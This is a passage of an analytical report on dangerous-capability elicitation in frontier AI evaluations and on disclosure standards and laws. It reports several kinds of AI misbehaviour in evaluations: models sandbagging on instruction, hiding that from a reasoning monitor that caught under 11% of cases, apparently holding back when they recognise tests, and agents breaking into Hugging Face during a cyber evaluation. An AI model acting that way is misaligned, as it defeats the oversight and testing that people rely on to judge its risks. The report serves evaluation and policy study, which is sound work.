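Cutting off internet access makes testing safer but less thorough. OpenAI also kept its test environment offline for ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, and stopped Astra from installing additional software. These restrictions made it harder for Astra to cheat or escape, but also removed resources that a real attacker would have. OpenAI had good reason for them, since agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Such restrictions can widen the elicitation gap unless testers provide a safe substitute for what they remove.

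More effort does not always produce a better score, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 corrects an earlier statement about Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 had done best at "high" effort, not "max". Vending-Bench doesn't test a dangerous capability, but the correction suggests evaluators should try several settings instead of assuming the highest is the strongest.

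### Google DeepMind's tests

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested a model's cybersecurity capabilities in 2025. The model worked on a Linux computer through a scaffold that gave it tools. It attempted three sets of hacking exercises, ranging from undergraduate to professional level, and eight other challenges on skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. It reached neither of DeepMind's two cybersecurity thresholds, but it set off an early warning for one.

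DeepMind designed its early warnings to provide a safety margin. Under its 2024 framework, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the amount of training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. An early warning was meant to come soon enough that a model wouldn't reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. The margin also helps when testers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, as long as it is larger than the shortfall.

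Google DeepMind doesn't test every model in full. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. DeepMind relied on those results for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash because, according to its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Flash is less capable than Pro, which had not reached any threshold. This is sensible if the tests of Pro were thorough, but if they missed something, DeepMind would have missed it in both models.

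Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, but still includes pre-release evaluations.

These descriptions of DeepMind's tests may not fit Gemini 4. Google DeepMind published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and its *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. Neither source shows whether DeepMind's elicitation is now closer to OpenAI's long runs with many subagents.

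### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI made its most thorough public attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, describes the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. It means retraining a model to be as capable as possible at something dangerous.

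This was necessary because once people download an open-weight model, OpenAI can't monitor how they use it, ban them or withdraw the model. People can also retrain the model, so testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would have missed the abilities they could add.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the model practised tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. In cybersecurity, it practised hacking exercises in a coding environment where it could run commands and see the results.

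They then compared the retrained model with others. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. That comparison mattered because a determined misuser could already download an existing open-weight model. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

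Unlike most misusers, OpenAI had its own training methods and experts who knew how to use them, so its test was a fairly cautious estimate of what people could have done with gpt-oss at the time. The test is less reassuring about later years, because OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone invents a better training method. METR reviewed the approach and was one of the few outsiders who could question how well OpenAI had carried it out.

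OpenAI's main tests of Astra show no sign of similar training. OpenAI says it used scaffolding and prompting where relevant, and that additional fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more capability. Testing without such training is easier to defend for a closed model, unless someone steals the weights.

OpenAI also offers selected partners a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it found 40.3% of the flaws in a test where it could not see the source code, more than Astra did. The difference might come from extra training, fewer refusals or both. Either way, the general model's score was not the best OpenAI could get on this kind of task.

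### Models that hold back

Most elicitation methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model might instead do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a monitoring system to check Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure.

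When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can do this when told to, but provides no evidence that it does so of its own accord.

Reading transcripts is central to METR's procedure, so this weakens one of the main tools for finding elicitation failures. Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that Opus was considering either. This check has the same weakness, because a model that sandbagged without writing anything suspicious might pass it.

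Newer models also seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Evaluators also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own tests showed little overall progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. This is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and one may have had a better method. Running the same test with several scaffolds would help separate the two explanations.

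In experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered abilities that prompting could not. This gives developers another reason to fine-tune closed models when they test for dangerous capabilities, even if they think the models are unlikely to be stolen.

### METR's tests before release

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. This made the test more cautious, because the difference between versions was unlikely to make METR's results understate the released model's capabilities.

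METR judged that the model was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic, which told METR that the model had solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Anthropic also said the model had nearly reached the maximum score on a long task, while earlier models had solved between half and three quarters of it.

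METR's assessment was partly a review of tests that Anthropic had run. Mowshowitz has the impression that METR doesn't get to run many tests itself and relies on something close to anecdotes. Better elicitation matters less to METR's conclusion where scores were already near the maximum, but it could matter a great deal for judging whether the model can automate research. Under METR's own guidelines, an assessment should include a statement that another team would be unlikely to do much better, but the findings Mowshowitz quotes don't include one.

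METR has also tried an approach that depends less on elicitation. It estimated that a newer internal model was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3. Anthropic's researchers have strong reasons to get as much as they can out of their models, so their daily work may reveal abilities that a short test would miss. This approach won't work for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because nobody can wait to see what people achieve in practice.

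### Are the methods still basic, and are any secret?

Stein-Perlman's description no longer fits OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. One included a 29-hour attack with dozens of subagents, which is expensive and sophisticated even though the individual techniques are familiar. The description still fits much of the biology testing, where the ordinary model answers questions and OpenAI corrects the score for refusals. The tests of biological design are more demanding, since OpenAI gives models data-analysis software and, in one case, specialised biology models.

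A developer doesn't need a separate, secret method to elicit dangerous capabilities in safety tests if its ordinary methods already bring them out. For the browser attack, OpenAI used the standard version of Codex, which it had built as a product. Astra's ability to reason, use tools and work for many hours comes largely from its post-training. The post-training recipe is mostly private, but its effects are built into the model that everyone uses.

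Ordinary users can't get the helpful-only models. A developer makes them by changing how it trains the model, so the details could reveal something about its post-training. Malicious fine-tuning is the clearest example of a powerful method designed for a safety test. OpenAI published the general approach, but the method relied on OpenAI's own training system, which other companies can't copy from a paper.

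One detail in OpenAI's tests of Astra suggests that the company has stronger private methods that it doesn't always use. MLE-Bench Revised tests models on 72 machine-learning problems. To set a standard for comparison, OpenAI first used what it calls "a test-time compute harness", a scaffold that uses extra computing power to find good solutions. It then ranked solutions produced without the scaffold against those. The scaffold may simply make many attempts and select the best. But if it improves the results, Astra's reported score is lower than OpenAI could have obtained.

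OpenAI also cut the time limit in another test of AI research from ten hours to five. Both tests belong to the one risk area, out of OpenAI's three, where Astra stayed below the High threshold. It is unclear whether more time or the stronger scaffold would have changed that result, because OpenAI considered five tests together and Astra was also below the warning level on a test of finding bugs in research experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold later in the year.

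OpenAI gives too little information to tell how much effort it put into elicitation. It estimates that one part of its search for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It gives no comparable total for its capability tests. It says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", but not which ones failed or when it stopped looking for better ones. OpenAI's best tests are no longer basic, but readers can't tell how close they came to eliciting the most that Astra can do.

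## What do developers publish about their methods, and what are they asked to publish?

Readers of a model report need to know how the developer got its test scores to judge how much better someone else might do. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard list of what developers should disclose about these tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

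STREAM covers only tests that use a fixed set of questions or tasks to assess whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum. Details that appear only in another paper don't count.

The points measure how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for fully describing weak elicitation. Readers could then see that the elicitation was weak, which makes this less of a flaw.

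### How STREAM grades elicitation

Three of the 28 criteria concern elicitation. To earn the full point, a report must include everything in the middle column as well.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Added for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had its full safeguards | An estimate of how the tested version's capabilities differ from the released model's, if the developer didn't test the released model |
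| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on during each test, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
| Techniques | A list of the methods used in each test: prompting, sampling (such as keeping the best of several answers), tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | A detailed description of those methods, including how the testers designed the prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, and the limits on tokens or time |

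Suppose a developer tests a model on virology questions. The developer could earn the half point for techniques by writing that it told the model to reason before answering, kept the best of five answers, let the model search the web, and used no scaffold or fine-tuning. For the full point, it would also have to explain how it arrived at the prompt, show an example if possible, and give the token limit and sampling settings. A developer that used a public scaffold would only have to name the scaffold.

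Of the five kinds of information a developer can publish or withhold, the minimum mostly covers test settings. To earn the full point, a developer must publish part of the technique. The criteria don't require the general training recipe, but a developer that fine-tuned a model specially for a test would have to describe the data.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample answers for an imaginary developer. In one, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, and outside specialists spend another 120 hours on adversarial prompts. Figures like these help a reader judge how hard the developer tried, and a competitor could copy almost nothing from them.

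A criterion in another group may be just as useful for judging elicitation. It requires developers to report results under different testing conditions, or to say that they tried only one. The imaginary developer's model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and five attempts. These scores show that the model is sensitive to elicitation and that the standard score is too low, but not what an even better method would achieve. The developer can publish the scores without releasing the scaffold.

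### The exception for sensitive details

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out details that would help attackers and still get credit, as long as an independent third party has seen them. It can omit details of methods for getting around safeguards if it has shared them with at least one outside body, such as a government AI institute. If only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the report should include a statement from a third party that has checked this. The developer must still publish everything about its elicitation that isn't sensitive.

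The exception seems to cover trade secrets too. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard should not require developers to reveal proprietary methods, and they don't penalise a developer for omitting sensitive information if a third party vouches for it. A developer with a private scaffold could therefore get full marks without publishing the code. But it would have to show the scaffold to someone outside the company, which most developers are not known to do. How reliable the third party's statement is would depend on what they saw and whether they could have recognised weak elicitation.

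### Three model reports from spring 2025

Three of the people who wrote STREAM used it to grade three model reports in a follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit the standard.

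The sample favoured the industry. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to compare, which excluded those that had published no report on their leading model or almost nothing about these tests. An average over all leading developers would have been lower.

For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. Only one researcher initially graded the Gemini report, although all three reviewed it afterwards. The researchers sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. They had written the grading standard themselves, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could have graded some items differently.

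Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. Of the 23, 16 were met at the minimum level by at least one report, and 8 were fully satisfied by at least one. No single test came close to meeting as many criteria as the reports did together.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
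|---|---|---|
| o3, errors in laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 |
| o3, long written answers about biological risk | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 | 19 |

None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation. If only 16 criteria were met, even minimally, by any report, then no report earned points on the other 7, which Reed and colleagues say include elicitation techniques. So it seems that no company listed its prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold for even one chemical or biological test. The reports did contain some basic information about elicitation, but not enough to earn half a point.

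Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may have worried about helping attackers or giving away something valuable. They may also not have thought these details mattered. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. But secrecy is a poor explanation for missing test settings, because they reveal so little.

One of the study's examples shows how much a reader can miss when a report leaves out context. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and both scored 59%. The report did say that the model had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer, and when it ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models, possibly because the easier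 version had reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

### Has reporting improved since then?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and they called for further studies with STREAM or something similar. Later surveys measured different things, so they can't show directly whether the scores would be higher now.

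In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind named several techniques. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had improved its prompts for some biology tests by studying the model's failures. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared different ways of dividing up the time in its tests of AI research.

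OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-5 would probably have lost marks under STREAM. OpenAI said it had used custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but didn't say for which tests. STREAM requires a separate list for each test, because a reader worried about one score needs to know what went into it. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that readers learn much less from the words "custom fine-tuning" than from a description of the data and training method.

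The other five developers had disclosed nothing about elicitation. They were Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok 4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max). The gap between these five and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is much larger than any difference among those three. Outsiders can partly make up for the missing disclosure by running their own tests on Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, which are open-weight models. They have less freedom to test closed models.

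The detail in OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra suggests some progress, at least in cybersecurity. STREAM doesn't currently cover cybersecurity, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.

A much larger survey found poor reporting of AI tests in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the token limit, the prompt template or the reasoning settings.

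Developers documented less than third parties did. Where results from a developer and a third party could be paired, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. This may exaggerate the problem, since Reuel and colleagues relied on a database that volunteers contribute to, and a field could be blank because nobody copied the information from the developer's report. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to dangerous capabilities. But since details are missing even for these ordinary tests, fear of helping attackers is less likely to be the main reason developers leave them out.

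Results can rarely be checked against a second source, because only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Some of that difference probably comes from elicitation.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on what evaluators should report. None of it is binding, and most of it concerns evaluators in general rather than AI developers in particular.

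The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. It is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers, and covers only automated benchmarks. Adoption is voluntary. Other governments were still citing the January draft in July 2026.

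UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among members of the international network of government AI institutes. By February 2026, the members had agreed that an evaluation report should describe each test separately, including the elicitation the evaluators did for it. This is close to the minimum STREAM sets for reporting techniques. They also agreed that others should be able to replicate the results. But they left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, because openness about methods can help people reproduce a dangerous capability.

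The network's guidance in July 2026 was more specific about what evaluators should write down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record:

- every change they made to the prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the score
- which settings they tried and then discarded, and why they chose the final ones
- how much reasoning effort they allowed, and which company's servers ran the model
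- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them

A record of discarded settings would show which methods didn't work, one of the questions OpenAI left open about Astra. It would also show whether the evaluators stopped because they ran out of ideas or out of time. STREAM doesn't explicitly require a list of failed attempts, so the network's guidance is more demanding on this point.

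The guidance is less demanding about publication. It says that good records let others judge whether a test was fair, but it doesn't specify whether those others are the public, regulators or colleagues. Evaluators could follow nearly all of the guidance and keep their records private. The main exception is reasoning effort, which the guidance says they should report alongside the results.

The guidance is also narrow in scope. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it leaves detailed advice on AI agents to other documents. It therefore largely excludes the tests in which elicitation matters most, such as OpenAI's two-day attack on a web browser. According to the guidance, many of its practices also apply to tests of agents, and the network said it would work on agents next.

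### What the Canadian institute would share and withhold

The Canadian AI Safety Institute took up the question that the network had left open in February. It argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the test's purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest, which a company testing its own model clearly has.

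The institute names three things that evaluators should consider withholding: test data with dangerous content, findings from adversarial testing that could help an attacker, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. US officials have applied the last idea to DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale has withheld the data so that models can't learn it in advance.

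How much detail to share depends on the audience. The institute distinguishes three:

| Audience | What it should get |
|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand and assess the results, without details that would help someone misuse a model |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
| The developer or owner of the system | Detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can fix them |

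This scheme works well for an outside evaluator that has found a way past a model's safeguards. The evaluator would tell the developer exactly how it did so, give a government institute the details under secure conditions, and publish only a general description. The scheme works less well when the developer runs the test, because the developer already has all the details and has to decide what the institute and the public should see.

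The institute doesn't list trade secrets among its reasons for withholding information. A developer following its advice could keep a jailbreak secret but would have more trouble justifying secrecy about an ordinary scaffold, unless the scaffold would help attackers. Many scaffolds would help them to some degree, and the institute doesn't say how useful a method has to be to attackers before evaluators should withhold it.

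The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, is more accommodating. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that transparency about methods helps others reproduce and assess a test, but also mentions that the law may protect some kinds of information. It proposes a compromise in which developers publish some of the prompts or data and hide the rest. That could keep a set of test questions useful, but it is harder to apply to a scaffold, since a reader may not be able to judge how well a program works from half of it.

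### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply in other ways. The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were set to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information and access to models, and can have a model recalled.

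The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code that covers elicitation. Companies that sign it promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must also send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time they release the model in the EU. The report must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations.

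The random examples are a useful check on the company's description. If an official finds that the model misread its instructions or refused to answer in two out of five examples, the elicitation was probably poor, regardless of how the company describes it. Five examples are too few to reveal a rare problem, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Companies may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it, so they can't remove information to protect trade secrets. The Commission must by law keep the trade secrets it receives confidential. A developer with a private scaffold would therefore have to explain to the regulator how it used the scaffold, although the code is less precise than STREAM about which details to give.

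The public sees much less. When publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, signatories publish a summary of the report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company could comply without publishing anything about elicitation.

The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, though it doesn't require companies to give outsiders what they would need to reproduce them. In the preamble, signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods could save effort, but this doesn't commit them to sharing any.

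Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It still has to comply with the Act, which requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and give it to the AI Office on request.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

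SB 53 doesn't mention elicitation. A company could cover the main points the law requires by writing that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, found that the model was below its threshold, and used an outside evaluator. The law encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose, but doesn't require it.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. OpenAI's policy doesn't commit it to giving a reason for each redaction.

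However, the redaction rule will seldom reveal much about elicitation. A company has to explain only what it redacts, and the law requires only a summary, so the company can leave its scaffold out of the summary without having to explain the omission.

California's regulators don't automatically receive the missing details either. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. They don't have to send a full account of how they tested the models they release, so it is quite possible that nobody outside the company sees the method.

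A company that operates in both the EU and California can't rely on California's lighter rules alone. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write one framework for both, drawing mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. The developer could still include little about elicitation in the public version and give the AI Office a fuller account.

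### New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. If a test depended on a private scaffold, developers would presumably have had to record the scaffold too.

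Developers would have had to keep the records but not publish them, so the public would not have seen the method. But each developer would have had to write an account that someone else could follow, and investigators could have sought it after an accident. A company would also have found it harder to claim later that its elicitation had been thorough if its own records showed otherwise.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires developers to publish frameworks and lets them redact trade secrets. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

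## Why would a developer keep its methods secret?

One reason, given by Stein-Perlman, is that developers want to preserve their advantage. Secrecy also spares them criticism, perhaps lawsuits, and the time it takes to write everything down. These reasons protect only the developer, but secrecy may also protect the public, because rivals who learn a method may develop dangerous models sooner and attackers may learn something useful.

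The table gives a rough judgment of how far each reason would lead a developer to withhold each of the five kinds of information.

| Reason | Whom secrecy protects | Scores | Test questions | Test settings | Technique | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | The developer | Only for unreleased models | Slightly | No | Often | Yes |
| Slowing rivals down | Everyone, if the argument is right | Only for unreleased models | No | No | Often | Yes |
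| Preventing misuse | Possible victims | No | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Avoiding criticism and lawsuits | The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Saving time | The developer | No | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | Yes |

### Commercial advantage

Much of what helps a model break into a computer network also helps it with ordinary work. A scaffold for long attacks has to keep notes, divide the job among subagents and check whether each step worked, and so does a scaffold for writing a large program. OpenAI's browser test of Astra used Codex, the company's own coding product. If OpenAI had built a better scaffold for the test and published it, rivals could have put it into their products.

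Some elicitation techniques have little commercial value. Few customers would pay for a prompt written for one virology test, and most don't need a helpful-only model. A developer could describe such techniques without losing sales, as long as it kept its post-training recipe private.

It is also unclear how much a rival would gain from a scaffold. METR found in 2026 that Claude Code and Codex were hardly better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. If developers' private scaffolds are no better than that, developers would lose little by publishing them. If they are much better, secrecy is worth more to the developer, but outside evaluators without those scaffolds are also more likely to underestimate the model.

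The training recipe is probably the most valuable to a rival. A developer may run hundreds of experiments to find one change that works, and a rival who learns of that change, even from a one-sentence description, can skip the rest. Settings give a rival almost nothing to copy. Scores would show rivals how far ahead the developer is if they came out before release, but after release developers have little commercial reason to hide them, because they usually help to sell the model.

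Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express. They also worried that evaluators working inside the companies might take information to competitors. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

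Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators only a month earlier. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

### Slowing rivals down

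A developer can also argue that secrecy makes AI safer. If it publishes a method that improves models, every other developer can use it, and someone may build dangerous models before anyone has good safeguards. A careful developer would also lose some of its lead, and with it time it might have used to work on safety.

This argument applies to almost the same information as the commercial one, since anything that speeds up a rival is also worth money. It is a reason to withhold training recipes and powerful scaffolds, but not test settings. It also assumes that rivals would not soon find the method themselves and that they would be less careful with it. Not everyone accepts that faster progress is harmful. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that speeding up language-model agents is neutral or perhaps good for safety.

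The same essay gives an example of secrecy by an evaluator. In 2023 Evals, the group that later became METR, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of the agents it had built. Evals had no product to protect, although its arrangements with the developers may have limited what it could say. The essay argues that Evals should eventually share considerably more.

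### Preventing misuse

Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold some test questions, fine-tuning data about pathogens, and effective ways to get past safeguards. It is a weaker reason to withhold settings. UK AISI, a government body that specialises in these risks, published the number of tokens and the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated network, so it evidently thought those figures were safe to share. An attacker might use a score to choose a model, but developers advertise their models' abilities anyway.

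An ordinary scaffold is a harder case. A program that keeps an agent working for two days could help a criminal as well as a software company. But criminals can already use commercial products such as Codex, so a developer has to ask how much more its private scaffold would help them.

A developer doesn't have to hide dangerous information from everyone. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman recommends that a developer with hazardous tests publish a small subset and offer more to governments, relevant auditors and other AI developers. A developer worried only about misuse could accept this, but one worried about competition would object to sharing with its rivals.

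### Criticism, lawsuits and paperwork

Developers are unlikely to say that they withheld a method because it was embarrassing, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Disclosure does bring criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

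Some of the criticism has concerned elicitation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but found weaknesses in the evidence. For example, Anthropic had not used strong elicitation methods, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, when it tested whether Opus could disguise its reasoning. Anthropic had also described one score, on a test of carrying out a suspicious task unnoticed, as roughly the highest that maximal elicitation could achieve, but METR expected that further training could raise it.

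Anthropic later told METR privately that its experiments on that test had problems, and that Opus had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more likely to suspect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report. A developer that admits one error can therefore lose some credibility on the rest of its report.

Openness also helped Anthropic. The company answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of its answers led METR to drop a criticism or treat it as less serious. Developers can benefit from describing their methods if the methods are good, but mostly stand to lose if they are weak.

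Legal risk could also lead a developer to say little about its methods. Suppose a company records that it stopped looking for better elicitation methods because the release date was near. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would want that record. This motive is plausible, but hardly any public evidence shows how much it influences model reports.

Fear of criticism can explain why a developer leaves out its test settings, while concerns about commercial advantage and misuse cannot. A reader who learns that a model had one attempt, no tools and a small token budget can see that the test was weak. This fear may therefore account for some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports.

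Those gaps may also remain because nobody took the time to fill them. Settings should take little time to report, because the testers had to choose them to run the test. Publishing a scaffold takes more work, because someone has to remove confidential code, write instructions, and perhaps answer questions from people who can't get it to run. A developer can fairly save time by not releasing every program it uses in testing, but saving time is a poor reason to omit a setting such as the token limit.

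### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest recent case of a developer withholding evidence about risk involved Anthropic and METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR published the results on 5 November.

METR says Anthropic gave it unprecedented access to internal data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The material included:

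- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and how much computing power it used
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with important staff, on topics agreed in advance that left out particularly sensitive ones

Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speedup also met METR frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

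In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions about risk.

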